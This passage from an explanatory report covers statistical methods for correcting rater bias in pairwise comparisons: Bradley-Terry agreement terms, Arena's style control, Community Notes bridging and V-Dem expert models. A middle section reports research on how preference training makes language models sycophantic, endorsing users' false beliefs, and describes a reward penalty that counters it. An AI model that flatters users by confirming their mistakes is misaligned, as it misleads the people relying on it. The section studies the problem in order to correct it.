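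When both memos recommend the charge, *A*₁ equals *A*₂, so the agreement terms cancel. Such pairs show which memo is better without any adjustment, but they can't be used to estimate *g* or to link memos for the charge with memos against it. A useful set of comparisons includes both pairs with the same recommendation and pairs with opposite recommendations.

The model also assumes that each memo has a single score and that these scores determine the odds in every pairing. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes comparing language models. Votes comparing versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and votes comparing models from the same laboratory were 1.12 times as decisive. The researchers attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ.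 The paired memos described earlier share their evidence and differ mainly in their recommendation, so raters may judge them mostly on the recommendation. An estimate of *g* from paired memos may therefore be too large, so an evaluator should check it on ordinary pairs before using it for them.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Reweighting makes some raters' choices count for more so that the weighted panel has the mix of priors the evaluator wants. It needs the raters' priors but no agreement term.

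The evaluator first chooses a target mix of supporters and opponents, then weights each comparison by its camp's target share divided by its actual share. Supporters made 70% of the comparisons and opponents made 30%, so for a target of half supporters and half opponents, the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71 and 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67. The 98 supporters who preferred Memo 1 now count as 70 and the 12 opponents who did count as 20, so Memo 1 wins 90 of the 200 weighted comparisons, or 45%. If the target is instead the city's residents, 40% of whom favour the charge in the earlier invented figures, the weights are 0.57 and 2, and Memo 1 wins 40%.

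Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The 200 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 168 unweighted ones for the balanced target and 140 for the residents. The formula treats every comparison as independent, so the loss of information would be greater if six opponents had each made ten comparisons.

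On a more lopsided panel, the weights can become extreme. Evaluators often cap them, which improves precision but brings back some of the original lean. The next table shows a hypothetical panel of 190 supporters and 10 opponents with the same preferences as before.

| | Weight of a supporter | Weight of an opponent | Share for Memo 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 67.5% | 200 |
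| Balanced target | 0.53 | 10 | 45% | 38 |
| Balanced target, weights capped at 3 | 0.53 | 3 | 58.5% | 119 |

Without the cap, one opponent changing sides moves the result by five percentage points. The cap reduces the opponents' share of the weighted panel from half to 23%, and Memo 1 wins again. An evaluator could choose a cap that produces the winner they want, so it is best to set the target and the cap before looking at the votes, and to report the uncapped result as well.

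A Bradley-Terry model can also use weights, each of which multiplies a comparison's influence on the fit. Without an agreement term, balanced weights change the quality gap from +0.20 to −0.20. With the term, they change nothing in this example because the model already matches both camps' choices exactly. Reweighting is simpler to explain to councillors and assumes nothing about neutral raters, but its result applies only to the mix of camps the evaluator chose. It can also reduce the influence of a well-informed camp, which a later section discusses.

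### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, a website once called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, is the largest precedent for adding covariates to a Bradley-Terry model. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. On 18 November, its text leaderboard listed 9,191,536 votes on 422 models (Arena, 2026).

Voters tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, so a model can climb the leaderboard by changing its presentation. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called *style control*. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, it adds four features to the model: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as

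(*f*₁ − *f*₂) ÷ (*f*₁ + *f*₂)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the values for the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The software estimates the models' scores and the style coefficients together. Each adjusted score then describes a contest between answers of equal length and formatting, much as *q* describes a contest in front of a neutral rater.

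In that first version, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had the biggest effect. Li and colleagues warned that longer answers may also be better, and hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

Style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes scores with and without it for text, vision, search and document tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard's default became the model without style control in August 2025, because the effects of style differed there. Arena has also tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the model, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and that Grok-3 dropped in the ranking once the model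 accounted for tone.

In May 2026 Arena added two more covariates to several leaderboards. The site had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and the votes from these favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. The company covariate resembles an agreement score because it measures a match between an answer and something that came before it. But none of these covariates describes the voter's beliefs, so style control can't remove the agreement effect.

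Arena also reweights its votes, giving less weight to pairings that appear often so that models with few votes get fair treatment. The company reported that this widens confidence intervals and so produces more ties, as in the council's example.

#### How much the adjustment changes

Huang and colleagues used Arena's method to compare a model the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained with the best model the AI agents had trained. Without style control, NVIDIA's model scored 1,182 and the agents' model scored 1,161, which means NVIDIA's would win about 53% of votes between them. With style control, their scores were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

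The coefficients varied between groups of voters. The coefficient for list items was 0.294 in the first round and 0.222 in the second, compared with the 0.031 that Arena published in 2024. The smaller experiment's estimates are uncertain, but in both rounds the 95% interval for lists lies entirely above Arena's figure. LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable over time on its own site. An evaluator should therefore estimate *g* from the panel whose choices need adjusting, and be wary of using a value estimated elsewhere.

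The clearest warning about such adjustments comes from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Arena. The analysis controlled for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48. Yet the statistical model correctly predicted only 64.2% of votes with all the features, compared with 63.5% with formatting alone. The adjusted rankings were also no better at measuring capability when compared with outside benchmarks.

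Adjusting for length can remove a sign of quality along with the bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. Adjustment is easier to justify for a feature unrelated to the content. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for one such feature, how long an answer takes to load. An agreement score is more like length than loading time, because a rater may oppose a memo for a good reason. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and the council could do the same with its figures of 55% and 43%.

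In one respect, agreement is easier to separate from quality than style is, because the evaluator can hold the text fixed and change only the reader. The same memo can have *A* = +1 for one rater and −1 for another. An answer's length is the same for every reader, so style control has to rely on each model's answers being sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its rivals'.

### When training amplifies agreement with a false belief

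Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with its users' mistakes. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the user's belief, whether or not the rater shares it, and those that correct it.

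Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it, can create a gap in reward between endorsing and correcting answers. A choice between two endorsing answers doesn't show whether raters favor endorsement. Shapira and colleagues define the bias in the preference data as the average log-odds, over mixed pairs, that raters prefer the endorsing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, endorsing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this bias is positive.

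Endorsing answers can win most mixed pairs and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that they win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the endorsement is dangerous. They win 54% of votes overall, but their log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is about −0.1, so the reward favours correction.

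If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the reward is only guaranteed to favour endorsement when the bias is large enough to outweigh the model's error. For example, a bias of more than 0.22 logits is enough if every preference, actual or predicted, lies between 10% and 90% and the predictions for mixed pairs are off by two percentage points on average.

#### The condition for amplification

With weak optimisation, training makes endorsement more common if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger optimisation, it does so if they have a higher average exp(*βr*), which depends heavily on the few answers with the highest rewards.

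In this invented example, training can lower or raise the share of answers that endorse the user's mistake, depending on the optimisation strength *β*. Every correcting answer has a reward of 0. One endorsing answer in ten is charming enough to get 3, and the other nine get −0.5, so endorsing answers average −0.15. Before training, half of the model's answers endorse the mistake. With *β* = 0.1 the share falls to 49.8%. With *β* = 1 the average of exp(*r*) is 2.55 for endorsing answers and 1 for correcting ones, so the share rises to 72%, which a test with only gentle optimisation would not have shown.

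The change also depends on how the model behaved before training. If it already corrected a mistake almost every time, there are few answers endorsing the mistake for training to make more common.

#### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues then look for the mildest way to stop amplification. Of all the trained models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the original model, they choose the one whose answers are closest to those of the ordinary trained model. (They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) They prove that exactly one model meets this description, and that a developer can get it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every endorsing answer:

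penalty = (1 ÷ *β*) × ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) for endorsing answers and *m*₀ is the average for correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example with *β* = 1, the penalty is ln(2.55) = 0.94, which brings the share of endorsing answers back from 72% to 50%. Every endorsing answer gets the same penalty, so training still favours the better-written ones among them. However, a model that endorsed half of its users' mistakes before training will still endorse half of them afterwards.

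The formula sets a separate penalty for each prompt, and calculating them all would take too much computation for a large system. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, which prevents amplification only on average.

#### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher rewards to answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took questions with known answers from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added a mistake by the user, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

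They then tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement, and less likely to on prompts where it favoured correction.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, so whether it preserves the other benefits of RLHF is unknown. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Any such penalty also needs a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses the user's belief. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a strongly optimised model may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses.

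### When the person who asks also votes

Raters may favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief because those answers sound kind or supportive, even if the raters don't share the belief. Or they may hold the belief too, in which case the bias is an agreement effect in the sense used for the council's raters. Sharma and colleagues' finding that people favour answers that match the user's views fits both explanations.

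Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Someone who holds a misconception is likely to write a prompt that contains it and then vote for the answer that confirms it. An independent rater may not share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but it matters because Arena and the thumbs-up buttons in chat apps collect votes from the people who ask the questions.

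Arena's video leaderboards once collected data that could have supported a related test. They accepted votes from people who hadn't written the prompt, and a separate category counted only the prompt writers' votes. Arena dropped that category in March 2026, when it limited voting to prompt writers. Text would suit the test better, though, because videos rarely endorse a user's beliefs. A developer could record everyone's priors, then have prompt writers judge a random half of the answer pairs and other people judge the rest. If the prompt writers favour answers that endorse the belief more than other raters with the same priors do, sharing the belief doesn't fully explain the preference.

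For the council, it makes sense for someone other than the raters to write the requests for memos, although this won't correct the panel's own lean.

### When nobody knows which belief is false

The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so a developer has to know which users are wrong to use it. That was possible for the benchmark questions because they had right answers, but the council's question doesn't have one. A developer who applied the penalty to every prompt that contains an opinion would also stop the model from learning to agree with users who are right.

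A developer can still measure whether the advice depends on who asks. Shapira and colleagues note that raters can be biased towards endorsement on prompts from both sides of a dispute. Suppose the system writes memos for users who favour the charge and for users who oppose it. Before training, it recommends the charge to 60% of each group. After training, it recommends the charge to 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents. The 40-point gap is amplification whether or not the charge is a good idea. A developer could limit that gap without knowing the right answer, but this would not correct a system that gives both groups the same bad advice.

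The raters' own leanings need a different correction. The developer can record each rater's prior and fit the reward model with the agreement term:

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *r*₁ − *r*₂ + *g*(*A*₁ − *A*₂)

The rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ replace the memos' qualities. The developer then leaves out the agreement term and trains the language model on *r* alone. This treats both camps alike and doesn't depend on which is right, though it removes any part of a prior that comes from knowledge.

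In the council's case, the correction changes the reward gap from +0.20 to −0.27. With *β* = 10, the trained system would recommend the charge in 6% of its memos instead of 88%. But training also amplifies errors in the correction. The 95% range for the gap runs from −0.63 to +0.09, so the share of memos recommending the charge could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 72%. With so few comparisons, the developer would do better to collect more votes, or to optimise only on pairs of memos that recommend the same thing, where the agreement effect cancels.

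## Estimating raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone

An evaluator can learn something about raters' opinions on the congestion charge from their scores alone. A rater who marks up every memo that recommends the charge and marks down every memo against it probably favours it. Software can estimate each rater's viewpoint from patterns like this and adjust for it. Because raters aren't asked for their opinions before they read the memo, the question can't affect their ratings, and they can't misstate their priors in answering it.

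X, formerly Twitter, uses this method for Community Notes, where contributors rate one another's notes on posts. Li and Bakker took their data from Community Notes. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original system, then called Birdwatch. They faced the council's problem on a larger scale, because ratings depended on each rater's prior beliefs, which nobody had recorded.

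### The Community Notes model

The model predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Ratings run from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as in Li and Bakker's study. The overall mean, *μ*, is the general tendency to rate notes helpful. The rater intercept, *i*ᵤ, is the rater's leniency, the negative of severity. The rater factor, *f*ᵤ, and the note factor, *f*ₙ, are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for.

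The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ plays the same role as *δA* in the first section's equation. In that equation the evaluator measures *A* and estimates only *δ*, whereas here the software has to estimate both factors from the ratings. It starts with small random factors and repeatedly adjusts every number to reduce the squared errors, so people who rate many notes alike end up with similar factors.

The software also adds a penalty for large values, which stops a handful of ratings from producing an extreme estimate. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings with penalty weights that match X's code, 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. An intercept is penalized five times as heavily as a factor of the same size, so the model explains as much of the ratings as it can through viewpoints. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026)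 explains that a high note intercept then indicates that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful.

X decides whether to publish a note based mainly on this intercept. In an earlier refit by Andreou and Sirivianos, a randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time.

In an invented example, 70 supporters of the charge and 30 opponents mark memos as helpful or not. The software has already used their earlier ratings to place supporters at +1 and opponents at −1. Memo 3 lists the arguments on both sides and makes no recommendation.

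| | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | Raw share | *μ* + *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 (for the charge) | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Memo 3 (no recommendation) | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 | 0 |

For Memo 1, 0.55 + 0.35 gives the supporters' 90% and 0.55 − 0.35 gives the opponents' 20%. Memo 1 has the larger raw share but the lower intercept. No rating can exceed 1, so a memo that one camp rejects completely can't have an intercept above 0.5, however much the other camp likes it. People call this *bridging*, because a high intercept requires approval from both sides.

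### Where the neutral point falls

The invented case took it for granted that zero lies halfway between the camps, but ratings alone don't determine where zero is. The software can add a constant to every rater's factor and change the intercepts to compensate, and every predicted rating stays the same. With the council's original scores out of 10, and memo factors of +2 and −2, all of these fit perfectly:

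| Position of zero | Supporters' factor | Opponents' factor | *μ* + *i*ₙ, Memo 1 | *μ* + *i*ₙ, Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the camps | +1 | −1 | 6 | 7 |
| Where the two memos tie | +0.75 | −1.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| At the panel's average | +0.67 | −1.33 | 6.67 | 6.33 |

Only the penalties can determine the estimates. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when the factors average zero, which returns the raw means. The penalty on note intercepts is smallest when the memos tie. Neither is smallest at the halfway point, which gave the regression's answer of 6 and 7.

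A platform with millions of notes can set the neutral point better, because the penalty on intercepts then pulls zero towards the point where notes from the two sides do about equally well on average. That point is fair if both sides write equally good notes. A recorded prior doesn't require this assumption, because a probability of 50% means undecided whoever else is on the panel.

### How well the selected notes work

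Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared their model with an earlier rule that accepted a note when 84% of its ratings were helpful. They showed notes to representative samples of Twitter users and asked whether each note was helpful and whether people agreed with the claims in the post. The model's notes did better than the earlier rule's on helpfulness across political groups and on understanding of the post. On Twitter, people who saw the model's notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts.

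Later studies examined published notes without comparing rules for selecting them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these studies. One found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and a third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. These results are good, but a simpler rule might have selected many of the same notes.

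The model's errors are probably more common among the notes it leaves out. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the model on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. It suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters.

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, so Community Notes has become a large test of how people rate AI writing. Miller and colleagues, who run the system, report that the number of notes rated helpful each day had grown by 86% by September 2026, with help from the AI writers. In June 2026 a single AI system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X published. People still do all the rating that decides which notes are published, and a note needs about ten ratings to have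 a realistic chance of publication.

The Community Writer's developers trained its model on records of what contributors had found helpful. If the viewpoint adjustment misses some of the raters' lean, this training can pass that lean on to new notes, as can happen with the reward models described in the previous section. Meta has also adopted the bridging idea. According to its *Community Notes* page, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

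### What the estimated viewpoint measures

The software finds whichever scale best explains the disagreements in the ratings, and nobody specifies in advance that it should be political. Andreou and Sirivianos report that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared X's rater and note positions with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that they lined up with left and right.

Raters also differ in ways that a left-right scale doesn't capture. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second scale, their model predicted held-out ratings better, while a third scale added little. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people in the same party can differ sharply in that trust. If both find a note helpful, people who usually disagree have agreed on it, but a model with one scale puts them in the same place and doesn't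 count their agreement as bridging a divide.

They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those near the middle of the trust scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. This doesn't prove that X is rejecting good notes, because the notes had equally low intercepts under both versions of the model and some may be less helpful.

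Raters of the council's memos might likewise divide over whether they trust the city's traffic forecasts or whether they like long reports. If they divided most over length, a model with one scale would adjust for that preference and leave most of the agreement effect in the memos' scores.

### Expert ratings of countries

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project also adjusts ratings without asking for the rater's opinion of the case, but it estimates how each expert uses the rating scale. More than 4,200 experts rate countries on questions such as how free citizens are from political killings, on a scale from 0, "not respected by public authorities", to 4, "fully respected". About five experts rate each country for each year. Nobody can look up the right answer, and one expert may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "mostly" for the same conditions.

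*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error and then sorts that perception into a category. Experts can differ in their thresholds between categories and in the typical size of their errors, whereas the basic Rasch model uses one set of thresholds for everyone. In an invented example, a country's true level is 0.8, and the threshold for "mostly respected" is 0.5 for one expert and 1.0 for another. If both have a typical error of 0.5, the first rates the country "mostly respected" or higher 73% of the time and the second 34%. The model can attribute that gap to their thresholds, and it gives less weight to experts with larger errors.

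V-Dem can do this only if its experts have rated some of the same cases, but most rate only one country. It therefore recruits *bridge coders*, who also rate a second country over a long period, and *lateral coders*, who rate several other countries for one year. Since 2016 it has also asked experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary countries that they can rate without special knowledge. These serve the same purpose as the memos that every rater scores in the council's design.

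One to three countries, depending on the question, still have no link to the rest. The model also assumes that an expert's thresholds lie near the average for experts on the same country, so a few bridge coders provide information about their colleagues too. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that where links are scarce, the model can't detect or correct differences in how experts use the scale.

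Starting every country at the world average is a standard assumption that can mislead. In a comparison with V-Dem's model, an alternative that did this lowered the Netherlands' score for freedom from political killings in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which every expert gave it the top rating. V-Dem's model instead starts from the experts' average rating, weighted by how confident each expert claims to be.

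The council could use the vignette method by asking raters to score a memo about an imaginary town's library opening hours. That would help show which raters are strict, but it wouldn't reveal anyone's opinion of the charge.

### Whether pessimistic experts lower the scores

V-Dem's model gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years. If experts everywhere became gloomier at the same time, the estimated scores would fall much as they would if democracy had declined.

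Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that something like this may have happened. They examined indicators that need little judgment, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert ratings showed one. They suggest that the difference could come from coder bias, or from leaders now weakening democracy in subtler ways that these indicators miss. Replying to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they stress that their claim is about the global average and that they don't accuse experts of misjudging any particular country.

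In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by recording experts' beliefs, which could not be inferred from the ratings alone. Several of these researchers also help build V-Dem's model. Of the 334 V-Dem experts who answered, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

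To see whether the general belief caused the specific one, they asked a random half of the experts about the world first. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means a steeper decline, those experts averaged 0.31 for their own country's democracy, compared with 0.35 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but their ratings of local restaurants fell by a significant 0.08. Reminders of bad news about the world seem to have affected answers outside the experts' field more than answers within it.

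This experiment tests reactivity, because it changed when experts thought about the world without changing their beliefs about it. Most of them were already pessimistic, so reminding them to think about the world can't show how an optimist would have rated the same country.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' beliefs with their ratings. Experts who saw more global decline had recorded slightly more decline in their own country between 2012 and 2023, but their views of local trends predicted their ratings better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the predicted change in the liberal democracy ratings was −0.03 for a group as pessimistic as the real one and +0.04 for an equally optimistic one. They call the effect minor, but the average decline these experts recorded on the same questions was only 0.03, so a shift of 0.07 would matter to a dispute about the trend. The comparison can't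 show whether pessimism affected the ratings, since an expert who has watched one country's courts lose their independence has good reason both to rate it lower and to worry about other countries.

Evidence from the United States supports Little and Meng more. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compared political scientists' forecasts with what happened and found them far too pessimistic. On average the experts rated American democracy at 65 out of 100, while those whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic gave it 70. Bright Line Watch could measure this pessimism because its forecasts could be checked against events, unlike answers to a question about the general state of the world. But its questions changed from one survey to the next, so it can't tell whether pessimism has grown, and only growing pessimism would create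 a false decline.

### Choosing between inferred and recorded viewpoints

For the council's six raters, asking about their viewpoints is clearly better than estimating them from ratings. Each rater scores two memos, and the Community Notes model fits two numbers per person, an intercept and a factor, so it can reproduce any pair of scores exactly, including mistaken ones. Andreou and Sirivianos kept only raters with at least ten ratings. They also found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes, and that the Greek figure rose to 11.68% when they held the number of ratings per note constant. A small community can have a smaller share of its notes published simply because too few people rate them.

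The software also infers viewpoints from the same scores it will then adjust. If the supporters marked Memo 2 down because they had found a mistake in its traffic figures, the software would have only the low scores from the same four people, not the reason for them. The memo can't influence a prior recorded beforehand, although the regression can still attribute low scores to disagreement when the mistake caused them.

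Bridging favours advice that doesn't divide raters, which suits X better than the council. X can leave a disputed note unpublished, but the council has to vote on the charge, and a memo that offends no one may not address the question it was meant to answer. If the factor's zero point is halfway between the camps, the intercept can still be used to compare memos for and against the charge. However, X also rejects notes with a large factor, and applying that rule to memos would remove most of the useful ones.

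Inferring viewpoints from ratings has advantages when thousands of volunteers each rate many items on many subjects, because asking every contributor for a prior on every post would be impractical and many would skip the question. Contributors also choose which notes to rate, and Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to rate content from the other side, so a raw average would be unfairly low for a note that attracted hostile readers.

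Even so, raters can react to the method. Twitter introduced the model on 28 February 2022 with a banner on the rating screen explaining that majority rule would no longer decide which notes appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before that date with the seven months after it and finds less polarization. Contributors may have become more even-handed once they knew that votes from one side wouldn't be enough, though a comparison over time can't rule out other causes. Raters could also rate tactically. A supporter of the charge might build up a moderate record by praising memos against minor schemes, then use it to help the memo they care about most.

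Data-protection law also applies to this method. A score that correlates with left-right political position may reveal a rater's political opinions as clearly as an answer on a form, and the rater may not know the score exists.

A larger council panel could use both methods. In the plan for 60 raters who each score ten of 34 memos, every rater would just meet the ten-rating minimum. The evaluator could fit the Community Notes model without the recorded priors and then plot each rater's factor against their prior. If the two correlate, the council could rely on inferred viewpoints for later memos on the same subject and ask only new raters for their priors. If they don't, the panel's main disagreement is about something other than the charge, and the evaluator could look for it first in the reasons raters gave for their priors.

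## When adjustment removes expertise along with bias

All the adjustments described so far, whether they use stated or inferred priors, remove the effect of agreement from the ratings. That is a mistake if the priors come from knowledge. A transport economist may mark down the memo against the congestion charge because they know from years of research that such charges work. The economist's agreement with Memo 1, which supports the charge, is then evidence that it gives good advice, and subtracting that agreement makes the ratings worse.

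### Why a careful rater favours advice they agree with

In this invented case, a rater is 80% sure that the charge is the better option. The memo comes from an adviser who is equally likely to be good or poor. A good adviser recommends the better option 90% of the time, and a poor one does so 50% of the time.

If the memo recommends the charge, the rater can work out how likely each kind of adviser was to write it. A good adviser would recommend the charge with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. The chance that the author is good is therefore

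0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5) = 60%.

A good adviser would recommend against the charge with probability 0.26, so if the memo does so, the chance that its author is good falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) = 34%.

The rater ends up about 25 percentage points more confident in an adviser who agrees with them than in one who disagrees. An opponent of the charge who is 80% sure it is the worse option gets the same two figures reversed. If both raters turned these probabilities into scores, an evaluator would find an agreement effect even though neither had made a reasoning error.

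| Rater's prior for the charge | Chance the author is good, memo for the charge | Chance the author is good, memo against | Gap, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 25 points |
| 95% | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

A rater who is 95% sure and scores out of 10 in proportion to these chances would give the matching memo about four points more, the same gap as in the running example's regression. Disagreement also changes the chances more than agreement does. For the rater at 80%, an adviser who agrees gains 10 percentage points and one who disagrees loses 16. An evaluator who fitted separate slopes for the two would find a steeper one for disagreement and might attribute it to hostility.

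Jonathan Koehler defended this kind of reasoning in a 1993 paper that also reported two experiments. According to MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), in the first experiment Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies with good or poor evidence. They rated studies that fitted their new beliefs higher, and the difference was larger for people with strong beliefs, as in the table. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning* describes the participants as graduate students in science. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to trust a study's methods when they agree with its result and become sceptical when they don't.

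The second experiment, described in a blog post about the paper, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), used people with real beliefs. Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics a report each of a hypothetical telepathy experiment. The reports varied in whether they found evidence of telepathy and in quality, for example in how well the experimenters had separated the sender of a message from its receiver. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports whose results they agreed with. The tendency was stronger among the sceptics, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

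Sceptics have good reason for such a tendency. Someone who is almost certain that telepathy doesn't exist should suspect a mistake in any experiment that detects it, even if they can't find the mistake. The sceptics' written comments were also less critical of the high-quality report than of the low-quality one, whereas the parapsychologists criticised both equally. So the sceptics, whose ratings depended more on the result, may also have been better at telling good methods from bad.

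*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005; journal version 2006) applies the same logic to news. A reader who doesn't know how reliable a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports match what they expected. News companies that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, which can leave everybody worse off even though the readers are reasoning correctly. In the model, the slant is weaker when readers get independent evidence of what happened.

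The same problem can arise when a developer trains an AI system on people's ratings. Even perfectly rational raters would give higher scores to advice that matched their priors, so the training would favour such advice. There will never be independent evidence about the council's decision to correct this. Raw scores may therefore be unsafe to use even when the raters are rational.

### What the defence requires

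The 80% in the example has to be well calibrated. If things the rater calls 80% likely turn out to be true only 60% of the time, the prior should have been 60% and the gap between the two advisers 8 points. The other 17 points are an error caused by the prior, even though the rater did the arithmetic correctly.

The defence also applies only to beliefs about what is true. A shopkeeper may expect the charge to benefit the city and still not want it, and that wish is no reason to think worse of an adviser. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the two influences in four studies with 4,010 people. As a benchmark, some participants judged the quality of a study before they knew whether its result suited their politics. Others judged the same study knowing the result, and their preferences and prior beliefs independently biased their ratings. An evaluator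 could separate the two by asking raters both how likely the charge is to leave the city better off and how much they want it, because no theory of rational belief justifies letting the second answer affect a rating.

MacCoun adds that much of the research on biased judgment points to errors in how people weigh the evidence itself, which no prior can justify. He describes a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript. The methods were identical, but the results either supported the experts' own approach or didn't. Reviewers who saw unwelcome results rated the methods lower. They were also more likely than the others to notice a mistake that Mahoney had accidentally left in the manuscript, so part of their criticism was correct.

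#### Counting the same belief twice

Lord, Ross and Lepper's students judged studies in light of what they already believed, then used those judgments to strengthen the same beliefs. MacCoun reports that the researchers objected mainly to the second step.

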